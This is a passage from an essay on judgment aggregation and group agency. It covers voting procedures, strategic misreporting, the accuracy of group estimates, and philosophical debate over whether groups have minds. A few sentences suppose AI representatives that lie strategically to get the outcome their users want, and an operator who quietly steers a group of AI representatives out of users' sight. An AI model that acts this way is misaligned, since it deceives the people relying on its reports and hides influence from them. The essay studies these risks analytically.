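A group can also avoid contradiction by requiring more votes to accept a proposition. The workers need a threshold of more than three quarters, because the three reasons for the sacrifice and the refusal to make it are four propositions that contradict each other when taken together. If each of the four had more than three quarters of the votes, fewer than a quarter of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would have to accept all four, and no member is that inconsistent.

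Under Dietrich and List's general formula, the group needs more than n − n/z votes, where n is the number of members and z is the number of propositions in the largest contradictory set that would become consistent if any one of them were dropped. A company of 100 workers facing the same question would need 76 votes, but three workers would need unanimity. The threshold rises with the number of reasons, to about 91 per cent with ten and just over 99 per cent with 100, which AI representatives could easily consider.

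The drawback is that the group often has no view. Suppose 80 of the 100 workers accept each reason, and the 20 who reject it are different people each time. The company then accepts all three reasons, but only 40 workers support the sacrifice, so it neither approves nor rejects it. The company's views don't contradict each other, but it has accepted a complete argument for the sacrifice without approving it. The workers would keep their pay and the danger would remain, which suits those who preferred things as they were. List warns of stalemate, and it is worst under unanimity, when any single member can cause it.

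### Choosing the nearest consistent view

Distance-based procedures start from the members' complete sets of judgments. The group adopts whichever consistent view contradicts the fewest individual votes. The best-known version is the Kemeny procedure.

The three workers cast twelve votes between them. If the company accepts all three reasons and makes the sacrifice, it contradicts six of those votes, one on each reason and all three on the sacrifice. If it instead adopts Worker C's opinions, that the danger is serious and the measure works but the loss is too great, it contradicts only four. Adopting A's or B's opinions also contradicts four, and every other consistent view contradicts more. The three nearest views therefore all reject the sacrifice, as every worker did, but they give different reasons. The procedure doesn't select one of them, so whoever breaks the tie decides which worker's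 full set of opinions the company adopts.

The unanimous refusal can be overturned, because the number of contradicted votes depends on how the agenda divides the issues. Suppose the agenda splits each reason into four findings that must all be accepted or all rejected, and each worker votes the same way on all four. Overruling the majority on a reason now adds four contradicted votes, while making the sacrifice against everyone's wishes adds only three. The nearest consistent view then includes the sacrifice, even though no worker has changed their mind.

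Even when total disagreement is low, it can also be unevenly spread among members. If the company adopts C's opinions, C agrees with it completely, while A and B each disagree with it on two points. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) examines rules that take this distribution into account. Rules with the maximin property make the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, and rules with the equity property keep the gap between the most and least satisfied members as small as possible. If we measure satisfaction by the number of judgments a member shares with the company, only two consistent views satisfy all three workers equally. One rejects every reason, and the other accepts every reason and the sacrifice. Oddly, an equity rule could therefore lead the company to make the sacrifice because doing so disappoints everyone equally.

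### Why members may misreport their views

So far the members have voted honestly, but many of these procedures reward them for voting dishonestly. In the budget example, suppose that Minister 3 cares most about defence and that the vote on taxes comes first. She can then defeat the health increase, which she supports, by voting against it, and this leaves room for defence.

Premise voting gives members a similar reason to lie. Any one of the three workers can stop the sacrifice by misreporting their view on a single reason. Worker A believes the danger is serious, but if A denies it, the vote on danger fails by two to one and the company makes no sacrifice. If the company treats a tie as a rejection, A could also stop the sacrifice without anyone lying by staying at home, because the votes on danger and affordability would then be tied.

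If all three workers care only about their pay, each does best to vote against every reason. The company then reaches the decision they all wanted, but it records that the danger is slight, the measure is useless and the workers can't afford it. Two of the three workers disbelieve each of those statements. If the company later treats the statements as binding, this could do more harm than the original decision.

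Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate a decision from the incentive to do so. A member has an opportunity if, by misreporting some judgment, they can change the group's view on a proposition to match their own. Dietrich and List prove that, when members may hold any consistent combination of views, a rule offers no such opportunities exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never turns its acceptance into rejection. If a rule violates independence, so that the group's view on the sacrifice depends on votes about the danger, someone can change the group's view on the sacrifice by misreporting their judgment about the danger. If a rule violates monotonicity, a supporter of a proposition may be able to get it accepted by voting against it.

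Conclusion voting passes this test, but only because the group has no views on the reasons. Dietrich and List show that if a group also wants complete and consistent views, and the propositions on its agenda are closely enough connected, only dictatorships prevent manipulation, setting aside rules that accept or reject some proposition whatever the members say. The result applies to the workers and the court if their members also vote on the rule that links the reasons to the decision. If that linking rule is fixed, an oligarchy of all the members also prevents manipulation, but it lets a single doubter decide the matter.

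Whether members exploit an opportunity to lie depends on what they want. Dietrich and List call members outcome-oriented if they care only about the conclusion and reason-oriented if they care only about the premises. Under premise voting, reason-oriented members gain nothing by lying, because each premise is decided by an ordinary majority vote. Supporters of premise voting often hope that discussion will make people care about reasons. Economists tend to expect members to care about outcomes, and Dietrich and List treat the question as empirical.

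Dietrich and List prove that when outcome-oriented members all use their best strategies, premise voting and conclusion voting lead to the same conclusion. In the workers' case, anyone who favours the sacrifice already accepts every reason, and anyone who opposes it does best to reject every reason. Each reason therefore gets exactly the votes that the sacrifice would have got. Premise voting was meant to encourage deliberation about the reasons, but these members cast the same vote on each one to get the outcome they want.

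A member may want the group to reach a conclusion that the member doesn't believe. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming, but who will pay higher taxes if the group says so. This owner might lie even under conclusion voting. The theorems about strategy therefore require an assumption about members' motives as well as their judgments, and an AI representative's motives would depend on how its designers built it. A representative built to win the best result for its user would be outcome-oriented. People sometimes tell the truth because they dislike lying, but such a representative would do so only if its designers had made honesty one of its aims.

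Computer scientists have asked whether manipulation might be too difficult to work out. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding a profitable lie under premise voting is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. This gives most groups little protection, because the proof relies on agendas built around a difficult logical puzzle. Worker A could find a useful lie just by looking at the table.

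Rules that produce ties make it harder to define a successful lie. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) considers two standards. A cautious member might lie only if every possible result of lying would be better than every result of honesty, while a bolder member might lie if at least one possible result of lying would be better than every result of honesty.

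Rules that protect the least satisfied member can still be manipulated. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* proves that no rule with either the maximin or the equity property can be strategyproof. If a group gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, its members have a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are.

### Which procedure is right more often

A member who loses a vote may still benefit if the group makes better decisions. Suppose a group of three must judge two premises, and should accept the conclusion only if both are true. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other members and of the other premise. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas give the following chances that the group accepts the conclusion.

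| | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| One true, one false | 17% | 11% |
| Both premises false | 4.7% | 2.3% |

A majority of the three is right about any one premise 78.4 per cent of the time. If both premises are true, premise voting gives the right answer when the majority is right about both, which happens about 61 per cent of the time (0.784 × 0.784). Under conclusion voting, a member votes for the conclusion only after accepting both premises, which happens 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). At least two of the three must do so for the group to be right, and the chance of that is also about 49 per cent. With three premises, as in the workers' case, the figures fall to 48 per cent for premise voting and 27 per cent for conclusion voting.

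Premise voting is therefore more likely than conclusion voting to accept a true conclusion, but less likely to reject a false one. Which procedure is right more often depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise has an even chance of being true, both procedures are right in about 81 per cent of cases. If each is true 80 per cent of the time, premise voting is right in 70 per cent of cases and conclusion voting in 63 per cent. If each is true only 20 per cent of the time, conclusion voting is right in 93 per cent of cases and premise voting in 90 per cent.

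Conclusion voting does better in such cases because of luck. A member who accepts a false premise may also reject a true one, and so vote correctly against the conclusion. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often each procedure gives the right answer for the right reasons, meaning that no majority has made a mistake in reaching it. By that standard, premise voting always does at least as well as conclusion voting. In the example, premise voting succeeds 61 per cent of the time and conclusion voting 49 per cent, whether the premises are true or false. Being right for the right reasons matters most for groups that will rely on the same reasons again.

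Large group size also favours premise voting here. In a group of 101 members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, premise voting is almost certain to accept a true conclusion. Conclusion voting has about a 42 per cent chance of doing so, because each member is slightly more likely than not to miss that the conclusion is true. The case for conclusion voting is strongest in small groups of less reliable members who apply a demanding test that few candidates pass. All of these figures assume that members err independently, and copies of the same AI model may well not do so.

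Which procedure is better for the members depends on how harmful its mistakes are as well as how often it makes them. Wrongly rejecting the sacrifice could get a worker electrocuted, while wrongly accepting it would lose the workers a pay rise. A group that fears the first mistake more has a reason to use premise voting, even if premise voting is wrong slightly more often overall.

### Estimates in place of yes or no

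Combined estimates of linked quantities can conflict, just as majority votes do. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List treat this as one of three challenges, along with the risks that members may manipulate the group's estimates and that the estimates may be wrong. They mention AI agents as one possible source of estimates, but their main example is three experts forecasting a country's economy, where total output (GDP) equals output per worker times the number of workers.

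| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |
| Average | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

The medians of the first two quantities imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, and the averages imply €3,090 billion, so neither set fits together.

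No formula can remove the problem completely. Dietrich and List prove that six conditions can't all hold when three or more issues constrain one another in this way. Four are familiar from yes-or-no judgments: universal domain, consistent output, anonymity and independence. The other two are weak requirements. Fairness requires that if the members divide into two camps, each with its own complete set of estimates, the rule doesn't favour one set because of its content. Stability requires that if a member switches to the group's estimates, the group doesn't then abandon them.

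Averaging breaks the last of these conditions. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the group's estimate is 15, but if a member who said 10 changes to 15, the average rises. This sensitivity also makes averaging easy to manipulate. Expert 2 thinks the group's average GDP estimate is too low, and by adding €900 billion to her own estimate she can raise the average by €300 billion. She can't raise the median, because her estimate is already the highest of the three.

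The median is also a natural extension of majority rule, because a majority thinks it isn't too high and a majority thinks it isn't too low. It resists wild errors too. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at an English fair in which some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of a million pounds would have made the average far too high but barely changed the median.

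However, the median can't guarantee consistency, so it is no exception to the general problem. Dietrich and List show that with three or more linked issues, no rule can be consistent and free from manipulation while also working for all opinions, treating members equally and treating the competing sets of estimates alike.

Dietrich and List prove two accuracy results in favour of the median. The first assumes that members judge independently, are equally competent, and are each more likely than not to avoid overestimating any quantity and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. The median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and the probability that it is exactly right approaches one. Because the truth is consistent, the risk of inconsistency approaches zero. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since members often share evidence that may mislead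 them all. Their second result requires only that members tend to be competent on an issue, meaning that misleading situations are no more common than equally helpful ones. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy usually stops short of certainty because adding members can't correct for evidence that misleads everyone.

They therefore support the median only with qualifications, and a group that needs consistent figures must supplement it. The median is consistent if, for any two experts, one gives an estimate at least as high as the other's on every quantity, but Experts 1 and 2 don't fit that pattern. The panel can instead use a premise-based version, multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers, which gives a GDP of €2,756 billion.

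Expert 2, who expects €3,393 billion, can now gain by lying about a premise. If she claims that output per worker will be €120,000, the median rises to €116,000 and the panel's GDP figure to €3,016 billion. The panel must also decide which quantities to treat as premises. If it chose the number of workers and GDP, it would conclude that each worker produces about €111,500, not €106,000. Dietrich and List see no difficulty where some quantities clearly depend on others, but in a complex system such as an economy or the climate, it may be unclear which do.

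## Whether the group's attitudes are independent of its members'

Most procedures that keep a group's views consistent can leave it with a view that most of its members reject. Pettit concludes that such a group can have a mind of its own. Critics accept that the group's official view may differ from its members' views, but deny that anything besides the members forms views. The dispute affects how members could protect themselves. When a company gives up everyone's pay rise, its members need a check on the company if it is a separate agent, or on the few people who know how to use the procedure if the decision is really their work.

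### From the dilemma to a separate subject

Pettit's argument starts from a requirement, which he calls rational unity, on anything that has beliefs and intentions. If it believes p and learns that p implies q, it must tend either to believe q or to drop one of its other beliefs. If it wants a result and believes that some act would bring it about, it must tend to do that act, other things being equal. It may sometimes fail to do so, but without these tendencies it would hardly have beliefs or desires at all.

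Adding up the members' attitudes doesn't produce rational unity. In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of group beliefs only summarises what the members believe. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are. Later accounts are stricter. On Michael Bratman's, two people share an intention only if each intends that they act together, each does so because both have that intention, and both are aware of all this. Pettit objects that a group could meet even this condition and still, by convention, adopt whatever the majority thinks on each issue. It could then end up like the party that promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

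If a group has a shared purpose and corrects its views as a group to keep them consistent, which Pettit calls collectivising reason, it behaves as something with beliefs and intentions would, though only on the narrow range of matters that its purpose covers. Pettit considers several reasons to think this is only an appearance. One is that groups aren't made of mental stuff, but he replies that brains aren't either, since nothing about biological tissue is inherently mental. Another is that a group's judgments might need natural selection or training to give them a definite content. Pettit's answer is that they get their content from the words members use to state them. A third is that the behaviour might come from remote control or advance rigging, which he thinks hardly applies because the group forms its judgments internally.

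The reply about remote control is the weakest of these, because one person may have chosen the questions the members vote on.

Someone who has already counted the three workers as thinkers may still see no reason to count their company as a fourth. Pettit answers with the pay-sacrifice case, in which premise voting commits the company to something that all three workers reject. When the chair announces the company's intention, no worker yet intends the company to make the sacrifice or intends to play a part in it. The workers form those intentions afterwards, because the company has decided, so the company's intention can't consist of theirs.

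Pettit also calls such groups persons, because they can state their commitments and others can hold them to those commitments. If opinion polls find that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending on everything, it makes little sense to criticise the public for inconsistency, since each individual may have a budget that adds up. A party that adopted the same package would deserve the criticism. Members of a group that accepts such criticism therefore have something to appeal to when the group breaks its word.

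### What fixes the group's view

List and Pettit distinguish two ways a group's views might depend on its members'. Three imaginary companies illustrate the difference. Each has three workers, all of whom oppose the pay sacrifice.

| | Why the workers oppose the sacrifice | Procedure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | Each rejects a different one of the three reasons | Premise voting | Sacrifice |
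| Company 2 | All three think the danger is slight | Premise voting | No sacrifice |
| Company 3 | Each rejects a different one of the three reasons | Conclusion voting | No sacrifice |

Companies 1 and 2 reach opposite decisions, although their workers have the same opinion of the sacrifice. Members' views on a proposition therefore don't always determine the group's view on it, which is what the autonomy of a group agent means. Companies 1 and 3 also reach opposite decisions, although their workers have the same views on everything, including the reasons. Only the members' views on all the propositions, together with the procedure, determine what the group thinks, and the procedure includes details such as the rule for breaking ties. If the group lets past decisions bind it, those decisions also help determine what it thinks.

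Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. Pettit counts the procedure among the facts about individuals, since it operates only because the members are disposed to accept it. Copying everything about the members and the relations between them would also copy the group's judgments.

The group therefore isn't made of anything besides its members. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) describes List and Pettit as holding both that groups literally have attitudes, which no analysis in terms of the members' attitudes can capture, and that good explanations of what groups do shouldn't appeal to forces above individuals. Autonomy doesn't give a group feelings. Pettit denies that groups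 are centres of perception, memory or sentience, and calls them persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". If he is right, only the people connected with a company can suffer when it closes.

Autonomy does imply a practical gap between the group and its members. A worker in Company 1 can't find out the company's view of the sacrifice by asking colleagues what they think of it. Nor can the worker change the decision by persuading colleagues that the sacrifice is a bad idea, because they all think so already. The decision will change only if someone changes a vote on one of the reasons or the company changes its procedure. Company 3 has no such gap, at least for the sacrifice, because its workers vote on it directly.

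### Who controls the outcome

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, accepts that majority views can conflict but denies that the group controls how the conflict is resolved. Moen's example is a committee that must award tenure to a junior academic if and only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks only the research is good, and C thinks only the teaching is. If they vote honestly, voting on the two premises leads to tenure, while voting directly on the conclusion leads to refusal. List and Pettit take the fact that the same opinions can lead to different results as evidence that the group's attitudes are its own.

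The members may not vote honestly, however. If B and C care mainly about the verdict, they will vote against every reason, like the workers who cared only about their pay, so the committee will refuse tenure under either procedure. The result changes if B mainly wants the committee to recognise the research and C the teaching. In Moen's version of conclusion voting, the committee must bring its views on the reasons into line with its verdict, so refusing tenure would force it to deny at least one of the merits. B and C will so vote for tenure, although neither thinks the candidate deserves it. Moen finds the same pattern under the distance-based procedure.

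| | B and C care about the reasons | B and C care about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Premise voting | Tenure | No tenure |
| Conclusion voting | Tenure | No tenure |
| Distance-based | Tenure | No tenure |

The result in this table stays the same when the procedure changes but reverses when the members care about different things. Moen concludes that individuals' preferences, not the group's mechanism for correcting itself, determine the group's attitudes.

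This is less general than Moen suggests, because B and C may care about different things. Suppose B cares only about the verdict and C only about recognition for the teaching. The outcome then depends on the procedure again. Under premise voting, B votes against both the teaching and the research, and C honestly votes against the research, so the committee refuses tenure. Under conclusion voting, C joins A in voting for tenure, to protect the finding on teaching, and the committee awards it.

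Moen could reply that individual motives still explain every vote, and that the procedure is just part of the setting in which individuals act. But List and Pettit also say that the members' attitudes and the procedure together fix the group's view. Moen adds the members' motives, which help explain why they report the attitudes they do. The two sides then largely agree about what produces the decision, and differ mainly over whether calling the group an agent adds anything to the explanation.

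*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) argues that treating a group's attitudes as independent of its members' adds nothing to an explanation of what the group does. The paper relies on a principle of parsimony, which List and Pettit also accept, that we should attribute no more of a mind to something than we need to explain its behaviour. It also extends the argument to whoever sets the agenda, since choosing between a vote on tenure itself and votes on the two merits tenure depends on decides whether honest members award it. Even a chair who would never exploit this affects the result, because they have to choose some agenda.

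List and Pettit often compare members to neurons. They argue that we can't understand a group by following its individual members, just as we can't understand a person's behaviour by following individual neurons. Moen replies that members, unlike neurons, are strategic agents. A neuron has no preference about what the brain concludes, so it has no reason to misreport anything. This reply is good for a committee of three, where someone could work out each member's motives, but less useful for a firm with thousands of employees, whose motives nobody could trace. Moen doesn't object to people treating such a firm as an agent for convenience, as theorists of international relations do with states, so long as they remember that the agent is a fiction.

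Strategic voting can also leave a group with beliefs that all its members think are false, an objection Moen had already raised in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019). In one of Moen's examples, a party must decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. All three members believe that emissions cause global warming, but two oppose the cuts and vote against every reason for making them, so the party officially denies that emissions cause warming. Someone who treated the party as a rational agent would expect it to believe what the evidence plainly supports, and would have to look at the members to find out why it didn't.

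Moen concedes that people form false beliefs too, but thinks we can usually explain these by something like information being missing or hard to get. Every member of the party had the information. The contrast seems overstated, because people also deny plain facts they would rather not act on, and they are still agents when they do. The example gives members a reason to distrust what a group says it believes, which may matter more to them than whether the group counts as an agent.

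List and Pettit discuss strategic voting and suggest two remedies. A group can choose a procedure under which its members' existing motives give them no reason to lie, or it can try to change what the members care about, perhaps by creating a culture in which they approve of honest votes and disapprove of dishonest ones. Moen answers that the first remedy leaves the members' preferences in control. The second works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and actually give it for honesty. A majority that likes the result of a lie is unlikely to disapprove of the lie. List and Pettit admit they find it hard to see how a group could bring about the right motives.

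Moen allows that if members valued honesty for its own sake, the outcome would depend on the group's procedure, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. The argument is about people, who seldom value honesty that way. Designers might be able to make AI representatives that do, and a group of them could then have a better claim to autonomy than a human committee does. But whoever trained the representatives and set their agenda could still steer the group.

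### Whether members can carry out the group's intentions

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, asks why anyone should think that group minds are indispensable. One possible answer is that social science can't explain events without them. Roth finds this weak, since social scientists have rival explanations that mention only individuals. Another possible answer is that anyone who wants a group to achieve its purpose must keep it consistent.

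Roth then asks who this "anyone" is. It can't be the group, because the argument is meant to show that the group can have a point of view at all. A similar puzzle arises about how a group agent forms, since there is no group agent to reconcile the members' conflicting views until someone has reconciled them. In both cases, individuals seem to fill the role.

Once individuals do this work, the group's attitudes become less independent of theirs. Roth imagines three colleagues on their way to a conference in Chicago, who vote on whether the train from the airport is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Their votes follow the same pattern as the workers', so under premise voting they take the train even though none of them would choose it. If each of them takes it because they personally intend to abide by the group's decisions, those intentions fully explain the trip, without any need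 for a group mind. Roth adds that, for this reason, Pettit's later work with David Schweikard, in which members jointly undertake to make their group rational, loses some of the force of the original argument.

Roth's objection makes the group less mysterious, but it doesn't remove autonomy as List and Pettit define it. Each traveller intends to follow the procedure but still thinks the train is the wrong choice, so the group's view on the train differs from every traveller's.

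Roth's second objection concerns action. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday has settled the matter. On Saturday they may wonder which path to take, but they won't normally reconsider whether to go. Pettit says that when a group and a member want different things, it is up to the member whether to act in the group's name. Suppose the group has decided to do something and relies on a member, Andre, to do it. If it is still up to Andre whether to go ahead, the group hasn't settled the matter, and Roth doubts that it really intended anything.

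Roth considers two possible solutions. The first is that somebody else might step in if Andre refused, but often only one person can do the job. The second is that it is enough for the group to reasonably predict that someone will act. Roth replies that this misdescribes what happens when nobody does. If a department agrees to ask its chair to reconsider a hiring decision and no one gets round to it, the department has failed to follow through, but the prediction account implies that it has merely made a bad forecast. Roth instead proposes that a member can act directly on the group's intention, without first deciding whether to.

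Pettit's priority for individuals protects members by leaving each a chance to refuse. If Roth's objection is right, the more often members treat that chance as open, the less the group can intend anything. Roth was writing about people, but AI representatives that automatically carried out every group decision would give the group very firm intentions, because no member would ever stop to consider refusing.

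### Whether the theory picks out the right groups

In *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?*, Andric (2014) argues that if List and Pettit's theory makes a well-organised company a rational agent over and above its members, it also makes a car and its driver a rational agent over and above the driver, which Andric considers absurd. A defender could reply that an ordinary car contributes no judgments, so the pair never reaches a conclusion that the driver rejects. That reply would be harder to defend for a car that brakes when its driver wants to accelerate.

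Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, have the opposite worry, that the theory may not apply to actual groups. They argue that the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem neither describe how groups generally form judgments nor set a standard that groups ought to meet. They also examined how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments, and found that its decisions violated each condition in ways they could explain by looking at individuals.

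The violations alone don't count against List and Pettit, who expect a working group to break at least one of the conditions. In their theory, a group becomes autonomous when it stops deciding each proposition only by the votes on that proposition. The individual-level explanations challenge the theory more seriously, because they suggest that a group can look like an irreducible agent until someone studies its deliberations closely. But this evidence comes from a single board, and Alexander and Morley conclude only that group agency may take several forms.

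### Measuring collective agency from behaviour

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask whether treating a group as one agent predicts its behaviour, and set aside what goes on inside the group. Their approach is closer to Dennett's view of agency than to List's. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of the systems has, and they want a way to tell when this has happened.

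The analysis uses causal games, which are diagrams of how decisions and chance events affect one another and what each player gets. The version used here also represents the rule behind each variable, such as a player's strategy, so it can show how one player's strategy would change if another's did. Something counts as an agent, relative to a goal and a standard of rationality, if it responds to every situation as that standard requires. The main standard is best response, which means choosing whatever best serves the goal given what everyone else is doing.

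This definition alone is too broad, because a stone counts as perfectly rational if every outcome satisfies its goal equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

One way to find a collective agent is to compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which one agent replaces several. We can make a change in the detailed model, work out the result, and translate it into the simple model's terms, or we can translate the change first and work out the result in the simple model. If both routes give the same probabilities for every change that has a translation, the simple model is a valid abstraction. If its single agent also acts rationally towards some goal, the members together form a collective agent with that goal.

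Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no part ever adjusts its rule to circumstances, the whole can't be a non-trivial agent. This result holds if every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one and the simple model doesn't blur the information the whole acts on.

#### Two parts that pursue a goal neither has

The main theoretical example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get the highest prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

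Suppose one action leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and a second does so 90 per cent of the time. The chance of a reward is 70 per cent in the good state and 20 per cent in the bad one. An accurate critic will predict a 25 per cent chance of reward from the first action and 65 per cent from the second, so the actor will take the second. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and critic together make the same choices as the single agent, whatever the probabilities are, so the pair is a collective agent that maximises reward.

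The proof solves a puzzle from earlier work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. A standard test for incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has any incentive to influence the state of the world, but the system as a whole clearly does.

Two agents can share a goal without being one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate players can get stuck at 0 and 0 because neither gains by switching alone. They act as one agent if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

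#### How far voting turns citizens into one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point but are harmed by the world's total pollution, and each citizen weighs these effects differently. The researchers then made pollution less attractive to citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the pollution levels at which the votes would settle. They asked whether a model that treats each country as a single agent could predict those levels.

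They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reports worthwhile, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, it adopts the middle vote. Under random dictatorship, it follows the preferences of a randomly chosen citizen. The researchers trained the one-agent model on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on another 500, against a baseline that always predicted the level without any change.

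| Voting method | Reduction in error compared with the baseline | Average error, baseline | Average error, one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% (error rose) | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The VCG figure is unsurprising because a country that adds up its citizens' benefits has a goal of exactly the form the model assumes. The one-agent description is therefore exact by construction, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent under that rule. The random dictator's poor score is partly due to the lottery, since no model could predict from the citizens' preferences who would be drawn. Jørgensen and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism.

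A high score doesn't show that a country is autonomous in List and Pettit's sense. Each country votes on a single number, so its votes can't contradict one another. Under median voting, the country adopts the level its middle voter wants, and it still scores 88.6 per cent. A country with one permanent dictator would fit the model exactly, because it would act on the dictator's preferences, which also have the form the model assumes. Moen would say that such a country has no mind apart from the dictator's. Jørgensen and colleagues' test can show that a group behaves like one agent, but not whether it serves its members or its ruler.

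### What the members would have to check

The outcome in the pay-sacrifice case can arise even when all the workers vote honestly and nobody is steering the company, so replacing the chair wouldn't help them. If Pettit is right about such groups, the members need a check on the group itself, such as a record of the reasons it has accepted and the power to reopen any of them.

If Moen is right, that record may contain only what people found it useful to say. The members would learn more by finding out who chose the questions, who breaks ties, and what the people with the deciding votes stood to gain. They would then need a way to limit those people's power, which asking the group to explain itself wouldn't give them.

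The group's view depends on both its procedure and its members' votes, so members have reason to watch both. Which matters more depends on the group. In a small committee of strategic voters, the people matter most. In an old institution whose rules nobody now remembers choosing, there may be no one to blame, and the rules themselves need examining. In a group of AI representatives, a single operator might write the procedure, choose the agenda and train the members. Inspecting the group's reasons alone might never reveal the operator's influence to users, and replacing the operator alone might leave them bound by a rule that overrides them all.

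## Rights and vetoes built into the decision rule

The decision rule could give each member the final say on matters that mainly concern that member, such as what a worker does after hours or what an AI representative may disclose about its user. This might make members safer when they can't easily check the group's reasons or the people who steer it, because the other members' votes, and the order in which the chair took them, wouldn't affect the outcome on those matters.

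Rights like these can clash with the unanimity principle, under which a group accepts whatever all its members accept. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2008) gives one example with expert rights, which let the people who know most about a question settle it, and another with liberal rights, which let people settle questions about their own private lives.

### An expert committee and two readers

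An expert committee must judge whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, whether emissions above the threshold would lead to global warming, and whether there will be global warming. Half the members are experts on the level of emissions and half on the link to warming, so the committee lets each half settle its own question.

| | Emissions above the threshold? | If so, warming? | Warming? |
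|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | Yes | No | No |
| Experts on the link | No | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes (expert right) | Yes (expert right) | No (unanimous) |

Each half of the committee is consistent. The emissions experts think emissions are high but won't cause warming, and the link experts think high emissions would cause warming but that emissions are low. Yet the committee has accepted two premises that imply warming, a conclusion every member rejects. Majority voting needs at least three premises to produce such a result, but two are enough here because each half can get its own premise accepted even if the other half rejects it.

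In the other example, which Dietrich and List adapt from the economist Amartya Sen, two people called Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read it, and wants Prude to read it too because the thought of Prude taking offence will add to Lewd's pleasure. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to know what Lewd has been exposed to. The table shows what each wants to be true.

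| | Lewd reads? | Prude reads? | If Lewd reads, Prude reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prude | No | No | Yes |
| Society | Yes (Lewd's right) | No (Prude's right) | Yes (unanimous) |

Society lets Lewd and Prude each decide about their own reading, and it respects what they both want. Lewd wants to read, Prude wants not to, and both want Prude to read if Lewd does, so society cannot satisfy all three.

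### The liberal paradox for judgment aggregation

Dietrich and List show that the clash is a general one. Besides the unanimity principle, their theorem uses three ideas.

- Decisiveness: a member is decisive on a proposition if the group accepts it whenever that member does, and only then.
- Minimal rights: at least two members are each decisive on at least one proposition and its negation. It doesn't matter who they are or which propositions they control.
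- Connected agenda: any two propositions on the agenda are conditionally dependent. This means that some view on one and some view on the other can't both hold, perhaps given further propositions on the agenda, although those further propositions are compatible with either view alone.

On a connected agenda, no rule can satisfy minimal rights and the unanimity principle, work for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments, and always keep the group's judgments consistent. Such a rule exists for any agenda that isn't connected.

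The proof generalises the story of the two readers. Suppose one member is decisive on p and another on q. Because the agenda is connected, there is a view on p, a view on q and a set of further propositions, Y, that is compatible with either view but not with both. Suppose the first member holds the view on p, the second holds the view on q, both accept everything in Y, and everyone else agrees with one of these two. Each member is consistent. But the group must accept both views because of the two members' rights, and it must accept Y because everyone does, so its judgments are inconsistent. In the book example, Y contains only the proposition that Prude reads if Lewd does.

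If p and q aren't conditionally dependent, a simple rule avoids the problem. The group takes the first member's view on p and the second member's view on q, and otherwise accepts only what everyone accepts.

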